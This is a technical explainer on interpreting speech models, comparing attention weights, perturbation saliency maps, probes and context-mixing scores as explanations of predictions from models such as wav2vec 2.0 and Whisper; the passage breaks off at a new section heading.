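# Explaining speech model predictions through interpretable representation dimensions instead of attention weights

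## What a speech model computes and what an explanation of its output claims

A speech model is a neural network that turns recorded sound into an output such as a transcript, an emotion label, the speaker's identity, a command for a device, or a diagnosis. Most current speech models are transformers, networks in which any moment of a recording can affect how the network represents any other moment. Even a small one has about 95 million parameters, and nobody can read through them to find out why a recording got its label. An explanation method instead identifies part of the recording, or some quantity inside the network, as what the output depended on.

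The explanation method that needs the least extra computation uses attention weights, which a transformer already computes. Other methods alter the sound and measure how the output changes. Still others use interpretable dimensions, which are coordinates of the network's internal vectors whose values track something people can name and measure, such as pitch. It helps to know what the network does to the sound before judging any of these methods.

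### One utterance, from waveform to label

The tutorial notebook *Explaining Speech Classification Models with Feature Attribution* (Shen, 2025) runs a small model on recordings of spoken commands to household devices. When one speaker says "Turn the bedroom heat down", the model correctly labels the action as "decrease", the object as "heat" and the location as "bedroom". Such a model is called an intent classifier.

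The model's input is a waveform with 16,000 samples a second, each a number giving the signal's amplitude at one instant. A two-second command has 32,000 samples. Seven convolutional layers first slide short learned filters along the signal. The first layer moves its filters 5 positions at a time and the other six move theirs 2, so together they produce one vector for every 5 × 2⁶ = 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds. Each vector covers 400 samples (25 milliseconds), so neighbouring vectors overlap slightly. Each of these time steps is called a frame, and the two-second command has 99 of them.

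The convolutions give each frame 512 numbers, which a linear layer turns into 768. Twelve successive transformer layers then update the 99 vectors without changing their number or size. The model combines these vectors into a single vector for the whole utterance, usually by averaging over time. Three linear layers, the classification heads, convert that vector into scores for 6 actions, 14 objects and 4 locations, and the model predicts the highest-scoring option in each group.

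This classifier is built on wav2vec 2.0, a network first trained on speech without transcripts. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) hid about half of the frames and trained the network to pick the true content of each hidden frame from among distractors. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) kept nearly the same architecture but trained the network to predict which cluster of similar sounds a hidden frame belonged to. *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) added noise and overlapping voices to some of the input and trained the network to predict the clusters of the original speech.

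These three models are encoder-only and convert sound into one vector per frame. To get a transcript, engineers add a linear layer that scores characters at every frame, and connectionist temporal classification (CTC) merges the repeats into text.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces Whisper, an encoder-decoder model. Its input is a spectrogram, a grid of energy by time and frequency, with 80 frequency bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds. Two convolutional layers halve the time resolution, to one position every 20 milliseconds, and a transformer encoder processes the result. A second transformer, the decoder, generates the transcript one text token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the encoded audio and the tokens already generated. Whisper works on 30-second segments and pads shorter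 recordings with silence, so the two-second command fills about 100 of the 1,500 encoder positions.

### Inside a transformer layer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for translating text. The version below is the one that Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, give for speech. Let $x_i$ be the vector of frame $i$ as it enters a layer, and LN a normalisation of its scale. The layer has several attention heads running in parallel (no relation to the classification heads above), and head $h$ computes a query, a key and a value for every frame:

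$$q_i^h = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)W_Q^h + b_Q^h,\qquad k_i^h = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)W_K^h + b_K^h,\qquad v_i^h = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)W_V^h + b_V^h$$

The attention weight of frame $j$ for frame $i$ comes from the match between $i$'s query and $j$'s key. A softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one over all frames:

$$\alpha_{i,j}^h = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_i^h \cdot k_j^h / \sqrt{d_h}\big)}{\sum_{m}\exp\!\big(q_i^h \cdot k_m^h / \sqrt{d_h}\big)}$$

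Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights, an output projection $W_O^h$ maps the sum back to full size, and the layer adds the result to the frame's old vector. That addition is the residual connection:

$$z_i = x_i + b_O + \sum_{h}\sum_{j}\alpha_{i,j}^h\, v_j^h\, W_O^h$$

A feed-forward layer then processes each frame separately, with a second residual connection around it (GELU is a fixed nonlinear function):

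$$\tilde{x}_i = z_i + \mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z_i)W_1 + b_1\big)W_2 + b_2$$

The details of attention vary by model. WavLM, for instance, adds a term to each query-key match that depends on the distance between the two frames. Each layer of Whisper's decoder applies attention twice, once over the text written so far and once over the encoded audio. In the latter, called cross-attention, the query comes from a text position and the keys and values come from the encoded audio.

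The weight $\alpha$ is one of several terms here. Frame $j$ adds $\alpha_{i,j}^h v_j^h W_O^h$ to frame $i$, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) observe in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. The residual connection also carries $x_i$ forward whatever the weights are.

### Encoded, mixed, used

People ask three different things when they ask what is going on in such a network, and the answers come apart.

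An explanation of a speech model can address three different questions. The first is what a representation encodes, such as whether pitch or the identity of a word can be read from the vector. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the frozen vectors. The second is how information moves between positions, known as context mixing, such as how much of frame 40's vector came from frame 12. The third is what the output depends on, such as whether the label would have changed if the pitch had been different.

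Suppose an utterance vector has only two coordinates. The first tracks the speaker's pitch, and the second is high when the word "down" occurs. The classifier scores "decrease" as 3 times the second coordinate and "increase" as −3 times it, so the vector (1.2, 0.8) gets scores of 2.4 and −2.4. If a deeper voice says the same sentence, the vector becomes (−0.7, 0.8) and the scores stay the same. A probe can recover pitch perfectly from this vector, but the classifier does not use it. In 768 dimensions, too, the classifier ignores pitch only if the direction along which pitch varies is at right angles to the directions that separate the classes.

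This could happen in real models. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) averaged each utterance's frames for a range of pretrained models and found that the direction along which the averages varied most encoded pitch and associated traits such as gender. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) found that the subspaces for speech sounds, lexical tones and speakers in wav2vec 2.0 models are largely at right angles to one another. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) probed 11 models in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* and could recover speaker information even from the deep layers of the larger ones. None of these experiments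 tested whether an intent classifier uses pitch, so the example remains an illustration. It also covers only the last step, because earlier layers could have used pitch to identify the words.

Mohebbi and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on one phenomenon. French *livre* and *livres* ("book", "books") sound the same, so a model that transcribes *les livres* correctly has to get the plural from *les*. The team used 1,000 recordings, each with a cue word like *les* and a target word like *livres*, that all five of their models transcribed correctly.

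In two encoder-only models, the tests give consistent results. Probes predict whether the target word is singular or plural best from its frames in the middle layers, notably layer 10. Context-mixing scores show that information from the cue word enters the target's representation around the same depth. Silencing the cue in the audio sharply lowers the models' confidence in the target.

Whisper behaves differently. Probes find number in its encoder too, especially in the higher layers, yet silencing the spoken cue barely changes the output. Confidence drops when the experimenters replace the written *les* in the decoder's own text with an unknown token, even though the audio is intact. Some of that drop may come from the unknown token itself, which is an odd input. So although the encoder represents the plural, the decoder mostly takes it from the text. The decoder probe's score of close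 to 100 percent should also be read with caution, because the probe scored very high on a decoder with random, untrained weights too. Presumably the word's identity was enough to reveal its number.

Researchers working on text models encountered this problem earlier. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues argue that being able to extract a property from a model is not evidence for or against the model using it. They propose removing the property and observing the effect. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four conditions for this test: the property must be present before removal, removing it must lower performance, the drop must be larger than the drop from removing the same amount of random information, and restoring the property must bring performance close to its original level.

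However, erasure may remove other information along with the target. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which removes whole attention heads, acknowledges this limitation. A drop in performance after erasure also shows only that the model needed the information. To test whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour, researchers copy it from one input's vectors into another's and check whether the output changes accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls this activation patching.

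### Why speech is harder to explain than text

A text model receives words or pieces of words, so an explanation can score each one. Speech has no such ready-made units. Hsu and colleagues point out that an utterance contains many sounds, with no dictionary of units to begin with and no marked boundaries between sounds. In Mohebbi and colleagues' recordings, a word lasts 369 milliseconds on average, which is 19 frames or about 5,900 samples. Neighbouring samples are highly correlated, so removing one changes almost nothing, and its score is mostly noise.

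Much of the information in speech also has no single location in time. The word "down" occupies a fraction of a second, but the speaker's voice is audible throughout. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, expect intent classification to depend on particular words, and speaker and gender identification to depend on redundant cues spread over the whole utterance. If any half-second is enough to recognise the speaker, a method that removes one half-second at a time may find none of them important, because the remaining audio still identifies the speaker. Different tasks also need different information from the same signal. Chen and colleagues note that speaker verification has to disregard the words, while speech recognition has to disregard the voice.

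Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, point out that self-attention lets information leave the segment it came from. The vector at frame 40 in layer 8 is still labeled "frame 40", but it may contain a good deal of information from frame 12, so a score for that vector is not a score for frame 40's 25 milliseconds of sound alone.

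### What an attribution is, and of what

An attribution is a score for each part of an input or internal representation, stating how much that part contributed to one output. In the simplest version, take the model's score for "decrease", replace one part of the recording with silence, and call the fall in the score that part's attribution. Silence is here the baseline, the reference input that stands for the absence of the part. Other methods compute the number differently, but all of them need somebody to decide what counts as a part. The candidates for the two-second command are these:

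| Unit | What it is | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | One amplitude value of the waveform | 32,000 |
| Time-frequency bin | One frequency band in one 10 ms step of Whisper's spectrogram | 16,000 |
| Frame | One 20 ms step of the encoder | 99 |
| Phoneme | One speech sound, such as the /d/ in "down" | 17 |
| Word | A stretch of audio aligned to the transcript | 5 |
| Internal dimension | One coordinate of a layer's vectors | 768 per layer |

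The choice of unit limits what the explanation can express. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Speech Models*, note that people can hardly make out pitch in a waveform, so scores on samples show when something mattered but not what it was. A spectrogram separates the frequencies, but only a trained reader can interpret it. Words are easy to read, but the model does not compute in words, and Fucci and colleagues prefer to score the smallest units first and add up the scores afterwards. Shen and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt that adding up helps. Of these units, only an internal dimension can represent a property that has no place in time, provided someone has established what the dimension tracks.

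A set of scores can be judged partly by its reliability and validity. A method is reliable if it gives the same scores when the measurement is repeated under similar conditions, for instance on a second copy of the model trained from a different random start. It is valid, or "faithful" in the literature, if the parts it scores highly are the ones that determine the output. A method that always marked the first fifth of the recording would be perfectly reliable, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

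An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person. Plausibility is easy to mistake for validity because the two often agree. If the scores for "decrease" peak on the word "down", they match what a listener would expect, but the model may have relied on something else that happens to accompany such commands in the training recordings. Conversely, if a classifier has learned to rely on background noise, a faithful explanation will mark the noise and look like a mistake.

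## Attention weights as explanations: the case for, the case against, and the test on speech

The usual way to explain an output with attention weights is to colour each word or frame by its weight and point to the darkest ones. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, list this as a separate family of explanation methods, in which the word with the largest weight counts as the one that contributed most to the prediction. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

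1. The weight on a position measures how much the model uses the vector at that position.
2. The vector at a position stands for the input at that position, such as one word or 20 milliseconds of sound.
3. The part of the input that the model uses most explains its output.

People rarely state the premise about position, and for speech it is the most doubtful of the three, because self-attention moves information out of the frame it came from.

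The premise about use has some arithmetic support, since a position that a head gives zero weight contributes nothing through that head. Engineers already use the weights for other jobs. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) mentions estimating when each word occurs, aligning audio with text, and guiding systems that translate while the speaker is still talking. For timestamps and alignment, the weights only have to show roughly when the speaker said a word. To explain a prediction, they must also show that the sound at that moment made the model write the word.

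### A speech model that comes with its own explanation

Meeus, Moens and Van hamme (2022), in *Bidirectional Representations for Low-Resource Spoken Language Understanding*, built a recogniser for spoken commands whose attention weights also serve as explanations for its predictions. An encoder turns the sound into vectors and makes a rough transcript with CTC. The system masks every token with a probability below 90 percent. A decoder then fills the gaps using the audio and the words on both sides, producing one vector per token.

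A class-attention layer then reduces these vectors to one. It computes its weights with the usual softmax over query-key matches. The keys come from the tokens, but there is only one query, a vector that the network learns during training.

Two such layers with four heads each form a module of 890,000 parameters on top of an encoder-decoder with 30.9 million. With the encoder-decoder frozen, the module gets 99.5 percent of the test commands right on Fluent Speech Commands, a set of instructions to household devices, and 91.5 percent after training on only 1 percent of the data.

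Meeus and colleagues write that the weights can be interpreted as the relevance of each input unit to the label. Their evidence is a plot for one command, in which "turn", "the", "light", "on" and "kitchen" stand out. They do not remove any of these words to see whether the label changes.

Most of the plot looks right to a person, so it is plausible. But it also gives weight to "the", a word that does not indicate what to do with a light. Perhaps that weight has little effect on the output, or perhaps the vector at "the" has picked up information from its neighbours in the decoder, which would make "the" a misleading label for it. Meeus and colleagues note that the layer receives vectors and that they added the words to the plot for demonstration. The weights also fall on text tokens, so they do not point to any stretch of sound. Meeus and colleagues suggest using the weights as a starting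 point for investigating wrong predictions, which is a more modest use and easier to defend.

### The dispute over text models

Researchers on text models had argued about this reading of attention several years earlier. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models with one attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting diabetes from hospital notes and answering questions about a passage. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain the predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

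To compare attention with other measures, they scored each word by its gradient (how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input) and by how much the output changed when the word was left out. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Depending on the dataset and class, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leaving words out. Ties aside, a τ of 0.40 means that the two rankings agree on 70 percent of word pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

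When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that τ was lower with the recurrent encoder because it lets every word influence every vector. The heatmap still presents the weights as if they belonged to single words. The lower τ therefore counts mostly against the premise that a vector represents the input at its position.

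Their other experiments changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. For one film review, the model gave a 0.01 probability of a positive review, with much of the weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace found different weights that favoured "was" and gave the same 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Then, on every dataset, they searched for the weights that differed most from the real ones while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the difference they found was close to the largest that their measure allows.

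The form of the model shows how this can happen. For a two-way label, the output is

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)\Big)$$

where $h_t$ is the vector at word $t$, $\alpha_t$ its weight, $\theta$ the classifier's parameters and $\sigma$ the function that turns a score into a probability. Since the weights sum to one, the total is a weighted average of the scores that the words would get separately. Suppose the encoder has spread the tone of the review so evenly that three words score −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Then the output lies between 0.009 and 0.011 whatever the weights are. The largest weight still shows which vector contributed most to the sum, but it does not explain why the review came out negative.

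In some cases, such as when the model classified a patient as diabetic, changing the weights did change the output, presumably because a few words in the notes are enough to decide the classification. Jain and Wallace also concede that gradients are not a ground truth, and that irrelevant words in a text may lower τ.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, so that mixing in the encoder could not count against attention. Their main models summarised each sentence of a review or forum question as a vector and then applied attention to these vectors. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the classifier.

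Removing the vector with the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, but the difference was often small. Across four datasets, neither removal changed the predicted label for 84 to 90 percent of documents, although the models typically assigned weights to ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because the evidence for a label recurs throughout a document. The same problem would arise with a speaker's voice, which is also present throughout a recording.

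They next removed vectors one after another until the label changed. A good ranking should change the label with few removals. Ranking by attention weight took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often took fewer still. For 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the weight order on more than half of the test documents. Ranking by the product of gradient and weight was often slightly better than ranking by gradient alone. These results count against the premise that attention weights measure how much the model uses each vector, even at the layer that computes the weights.

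Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They argued that a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so weights that an experimenter inserts by hand may be ones the model would never produce. Jain and Wallace had admitted this possibility. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so two sets of weights that lead to the same prediction may both be acceptable explanations of it.

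They proposed stricter tests. One replaces the learned weights with equal ones. On some datasets this barely reduced accuracy, so they saw no point in asking what the weights explain in those cases. Another trains a whole new model to imitate the original's predictions with weights as different as possible. They then gave each model's weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, and the imitator's weights helped it less. The original weights therefore seem to carry information about which words matter. This weakens the evidence from the experiments with artificial weights and gives some support to the premise about use, but it does not show that the largest weight explains a particular prediction.

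Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that whether the weights matter depends on the task. When a model classifies a single text, the query is the same for every input, so attention acts as a gate that scales each vector based on that vector alone. The rest of the network can do without this gate, so altering the weights has little effect. When the query comes from a second text, as in question answering or translation, the weights carry information about how the two texts relate, and altering them seriously harms performance.

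For one kind of task, this preserves the premise that the model uses its attention weights, but it doesn't make the weights a good ranking of the input. Jain and Wallace included question answering, where the weights depend on the question, and the average τ between the weights and gradients was only 0.17 to 0.30.

On this account, the weights in the first class-attention layer of Meeus and colleagues' model resemble the kind that matters least, because the query is the same for every command. Cross-attention in a transcription model is a better candidate for explanation, because its query depends on the text written so far. The experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith provide little direct evidence about it. Both teams worked mostly with recurrent networks and tested one attention layer, and Jain and Wallace left out tasks whose output is a sequence.

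### Cross-attention against perturbation on speech

Papi and colleagues ran the missing test on three encoder-decoder models. The encoders are Conformers, which are transformers with a convolution added to each layer. The base model has 125 million parameters and was trained to transcribe English on about 3,000 hours of speech. The small and large models have 474 and 878 million parameters and were trained on more than 150,000 hours to transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. The test recordings are speeches from the European Parliament, about three hours in English and six in Italian.

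For every output token, the team compared the cross-attention weights with a saliency map from SPES, a method that masks random parts of the spectrogram 20,000 times and measures how the model's probabilities for the token change. Cross-attention has one weight per encoder position, which here covers 40 milliseconds. The SPES map also has a frequency axis, so the team kept only the highest score within each 40-millisecond step. They computed the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores over all tokens and positions in a recording, then averaged it over recordings. A Pearson correlation is 1 when the paired scores fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

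Single heads correlated poorly with SPES, from −0.02 to 0.52 in the base model, which has six decoder layers with eight heads each. Averaging the heads within a layer helped a lot. The first layer's average reached only 0.111, but the later ones rose to 0.546, 0.578 and, in the sixth layer, 0.588, although no single head in that layer exceeded 0.517. Averaging over all heads and layers gave 0.577. In the larger models too, the later decoder layers matched SPES best, and the overall average was the best choice or close to it.

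The attention weights from a single head are therefore mostly noise. Papi and colleagues cite some timestamp systems that use a single head or layer, and suggest averaging across heads and layers instead.

The correlation could be well below 1 because the weights misstate how much the decoder uses each encoder vector, or because the encoder vectors no longer correspond to the sound at their own positions. To separate these causes, Papi and colleagues made a second map by setting random encoder output vectors to zero, again 20,000 times. Cross-attention weights these same vectors, so earlier mixing in the encoder cannot affect the comparison. The correlation rose from 0.577 to 0.752 for the base model, and by at least 0.03 for every other model and task.

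They attribute the increase to context mixing in the encoder. This is reasonable, but compression also affects the comparison. The input map loses detail when the team compresses it to 40-millisecond steps, while the encoder map has that resolution from the start. On development data, the choice between averaging and taking the maximum changed the base model's correlation by 0.11 (from 0.459 to 0.572), which is more than most of the increases. Compression may therefore account for some of the increase attributed to mixing. Even where the encoder's mixing plays no part, the weights and the measured effects differ considerably, which is evidence against the premise that attention weights measure what the model uses.

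Papi and colleagues also tested whether the scores pick out sound that the model needs. They deleted the highest-scoring parts of the spectrogram step by step and measured how fast the base model's transcripts deteriorated, on a scale where 100 is the best possible result. Cross-attention got 41.2. The SPES map got 52.9 when reduced to time only and 91.3 in full.

Most of the 50-point gap between attention (41.2) and the full SPES map (91.3) arises because attention has no frequency axis. A time-only version of SPES scores about 12 points higher than attention, because attention weights are worse at identifying the moments that matter. The full map scores another 38 points higher, and any explanation without a frequency axis would presumably lose a similar amount. In the paper's example map, the scores for every token concentrate in particular frequency bands, typically below 2,000 hertz.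 An attention weight covers a whole time step, so it cannot single out a band.

The deletion test also somewhat favors SPES, because SPES finds important regions by replacing them with zeros, as the test does. Papi and colleagues give no score for deleting random frames, so it is hard to tell how far 41.2 is above chance.

The strongest argument for attention weights is speed. On a single graphics processor, the base model transcribed the English test set and produced its attention weights in about 2.5 minutes. The SPES maps for the same recordings took about 27 hours, roughly 650 times as long. The maps took three to four days for the small model and six to eight days for the large one, while the weights took between 3 and 6.5 minutes.

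### How much is "half"?

The paper's title calls cross-attention "half explanation". Papi and colleagues get this figure by reading correlations as percentages. They report their average correlations of 0.485 to 0.633 as 49 to 63 percent of "input relevance", and the correlations with the encoder map as 52 to 75 percent. But a Pearson correlation must be squared to give the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit from the other accounts for. For the base model's best layer, this is 0.588² ≈ 0.35, or about a third.

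The table gives both figures for weights averaged over all heads and layers. It omits the large model on Italian speech, whose two published averages for the encoder map appear to be swapped.

| Model and task | Correlation, input map | Shared variance | Correlation, encoder map | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, English transcription | 0.577 | 33% | 0.752 | 57% |
| Small, English transcription | 0.633 | 40% | 0.706 | 50% |
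| Large, English transcription | 0.621 | 39% | 0.718 | 52% |
| Small, English to Italian | 0.549 | 30% | 0.659 | 43% |
| Large, English to Italian | 0.551 | 30% | 0.683 | 47% |
| Small, Italian transcription | 0.539 | 29% | 0.594 | 35% |
| Small, Italian to English | 0.485 | 24% | 0.519 | 27% |

On this measure, attention shares between a quarter and two fifths of its variation with the input map. Because that map is itself an estimate, the figure doesn't measure how much of the true explanation attention captures. Papi and colleagues acknowledge this and call SPES a "silver reference", since nobody has a true map to compare with.

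Random error in the reference lowers any correlation with it. If two independent runs of SPES correlated at 0.8, even a perfect explanation would be expected to correlate with SPES at only √0.8 ≈ 0.89, and a measured 0.588 would correspond to about 0.66 without the error. With 20,000 perturbations per recording, the random error may be small, but Papi and colleagues do not report how well two runs agree. Systematic error is harder to correct for. If masking parts of a spectrogram makes the model behave in ways it never would on real speech, the SPES map will be wrong in the same way on each run.

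The correlations may also overstate how well attention explains the model's predictions. Any map that marks roughly when the speaker said each word would probably correlate with SPES to some extent, even if it were made without the model. The paper does not include a comparison with such a map, which would show how much of the 0.588 correlation reflects the model's computation.

The comparison would also not reveal whether the audio mattered much for a given token, because the attention and saliency maps both lose that information. Cross-attention weights sum to one for every token, including tokens that the decoder predicts mostly from its own earlier text, as Whisper did with the silent French plural in Mohebbi and colleagues' experiment. Saliency scores vary widely in overall size between tokens, so Papi and colleagues rescale them too.

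"Half" is best not taken literally, but the experiments do support the weaker claim that averaged cross-attention from the later decoder layers gives a rough idea of when the relevant sound occurred. Papi and colleagues recommend using cross-attention only to supplement proper attribution methods. They tested transcription and translation in two languages, but no speech models built on large language models.

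### Attempts to repair the weights

If plain averages of heads are a poor guide, a better combination might do. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, propose a method for speech recognisers called LEAF-X, which gives more say to heads that concentrate on a few frames. For a given token, let $a_t$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ puts on frame $t$, out of $T$ frames. The method computes the head's entropy, a measure of how widely its weights spread, and converts it into a confidence score:

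$$H^{(l,h)}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\log a_t,\qquad w^{(l,h)}=\left(1-\frac{H^{(l,h)}}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

With 100 frames and $\tau$ (here a setting of the method, unrelated to Kendall's τ) equal to 1, a head scores 1 if it puts all its weight on one frame, 0.5 if it spreads its weight evenly over ten frames, and 0 if it spreads it evenly over all 100. LEAF-X averages the heads of each layer in proportion to these scores, then combines the layers using attention rollout, which follows the weights from one layer to the next.

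The concentration of a head's attention is a questionable measure of its influence. Transformers often have heads that put most of their weight on the first or last position regardless of the input, a pattern known as an attention sink. LEAF-X would give such a head a high confidence score because its attention is concentrated. Papi and colleagues normalise their attention weights to limit the effect of attention sinks.

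Two optional steps guard against this. The first multiplies each weight by the size of the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to that weight, much like the gradient-weight product that Serrano and Smith tried. The second switches off the cross-attention of each layer in turn and gives more influence to layers whose removal hurts the prediction. With these steps, LEAF-X is partly a gradient and perturbation method, and it requires a backward pass and up to one extra forward pass per layer for every token.

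On Whisper-large-v3 and read English speech, Ranjan and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.45 for LEAF-X, 22 percent below the 0.58 for raw attention (lower is better). Similarity between explanations of slightly altered recordings rises from 0.66 to 0.78. The closest competitor, a gradient-weighted attention method called SaCo, scores 0.51 on deletion. The estimated spread between runs is 0.03 to 0.07, so LEAF-X is probably better than raw attention but not clearly better than SaCo.

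Ranjan and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with those of Papi and colleagues, who found that SPES easily beat attention. In Ranjan and colleagues' tests, raw attention (0.58) did slightly better than masking stretches of time (0.60) and much better than two general-purpose perturbation methods (0.68 and 0.72). The difference may come from the choice of perturbation methods, since Ranjan and colleagues did not test SPES.

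The scale makes this hard to settle. Ranjan and colleagues say they applied min-max normalisation across the compared methods, which would ordinarily put the best at 0 and the worst at 1, yet the deletion scores run from 0.45 to 0.72. Without the raw values, nobody can compare these scores with numbers from other studies. Some of their measures also don't test faithfulness. One gives higher scores for overlap with the time at which the speaker said the word, which tests plausibility, and another uses an entropy formula that favours concentrated scores by design.

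Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, take a different route for text models. Instead of deciding in advance which heads to trust, they measure it. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ and scores a piece of the input $s$ as

$$\mathrm{score}(s)=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\theta_{lh}\,\mathrm{Attn}_{lh}(s)$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_{lh}(s)$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ puts on $s$, averaged over the words of the output. To find the coefficients, they hide random halves of the input from the model and record how the probability of its original output changes. They then choose the coefficients whose scores best predict these changes. With 2,000 training examples and 32 random removals for each, this takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. After that, scoring a new output takes less than half the time of one run.

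Heads differ greatly. When a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match, one head put its weight on the three field-goal distances in the report, while others weighted unrelated words. Across several question-answering and summarisation datasets, AT2 predicted the effect of removals better than a plain average of the heads and better than gradients. It did about as well as a separate predictor fitted to each output using many removals, even for a model on which the plain average did badly. Coefficients learned from a general training set worked nearly as well as ones fitted to the task.

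AT2 succeeds because it tests the first premise, that an attention weight measures how much the model uses part of the input, instead of assuming it. For each head, it checks how well the weights predict the effect of removing part of the input, and it keeps the heads whose weights predict this well. The attention weights take little compute to obtain and serve as inputs to a predictor, while the evidence that the scores are right comes from the removals.

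The same method could be tried on speech with modest compute. The base model of Papi and colleagues has only 48 cross-attention heads, so it would need 48 coefficients, and 64,000 runs is about what SPES needs for three recordings. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested only text models, and speech would add two difficulties. Their method scores words or sentences, which already have boundaries, but with audio someone would have to choose which stretches to remove. A weighted sum of attention weights is also still one number per time step, so even with well-fitted coefficients it cannot distinguish a speaker's pitch from the vowel that carries it.

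## Context mixing: measuring what one part of an utterance contributes to another

Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved attention weights by fitting them to the effects of removals. Another option is to include more of the layer's arithmetic, because the value vector, the output projection, the residual connection and the feed-forward layer can each shrink or cancel the contribution of an input with a large attention weight.

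Context-mixing scores take some or all of these steps into account when they measure how much one position contributes to the vector at another.

### Attention norm

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the vector that a head actually adds. In their notation, $f(x)$ is the input vector after the value transformation and the output projection:

$$f(x_j) = (x_jW_V + b_V)\,W_O,\qquad \mathrm{AN}_{i\leftarrow j} = \lVert \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)\rVert = \alpha_{i,j}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

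Suppose a head gives frame A a weight of 0.8 and frame B a weight of 0.2. If A's transformed vector has a norm of 0.1 and B's has a norm of 2.0, A contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B contributes 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40. B therefore contributes five times as much as A by attention norm, even though its weight is a quarter of A's.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, a 12-layer text encoder, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT puts very large weights on a separator token that marks the end of a paragraph, and the transformed vectors of these tokens tend to be shorter where the weights are larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so raw weights seem most misleading for special tokens and punctuation.

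They also used the norms to align words in a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest cross-attention score and compared these pairs with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8 percent with weights to 25.0 percent with norms. Attention in early decoder layers tended to be highest on the German source of the word just generated, while in later layers it tended to be highest on the source of the next word. If the same is true of speech decoders, it would help explain why cross-attention in the first decoder layer agreed so poorly with the saliency maps of Papi and colleagues.

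A norm has no direction, so it cannot show that two contributions cancel. Suppose B adds (0.40, 0), a third frame C adds (−0.40, 0), and A adds (0, 0.08). The sum is (0, 0.08), which is A's contribution alone, although attention norm ranks A last. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct for this by projecting each added vector onto the attention output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

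These scores sum to one and can be negative. In the example, A gets 1 while B and C get 0. B still matters despite its score of 0, because without it C's contribution would dominate the sum. In four text models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, zeroing the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens damaged predictions more when Cunningham and Muça Cirone scored tokens by contribution weights than when they used attention weights or norms. They did not test speech models.

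### How much a frame keeps of itself

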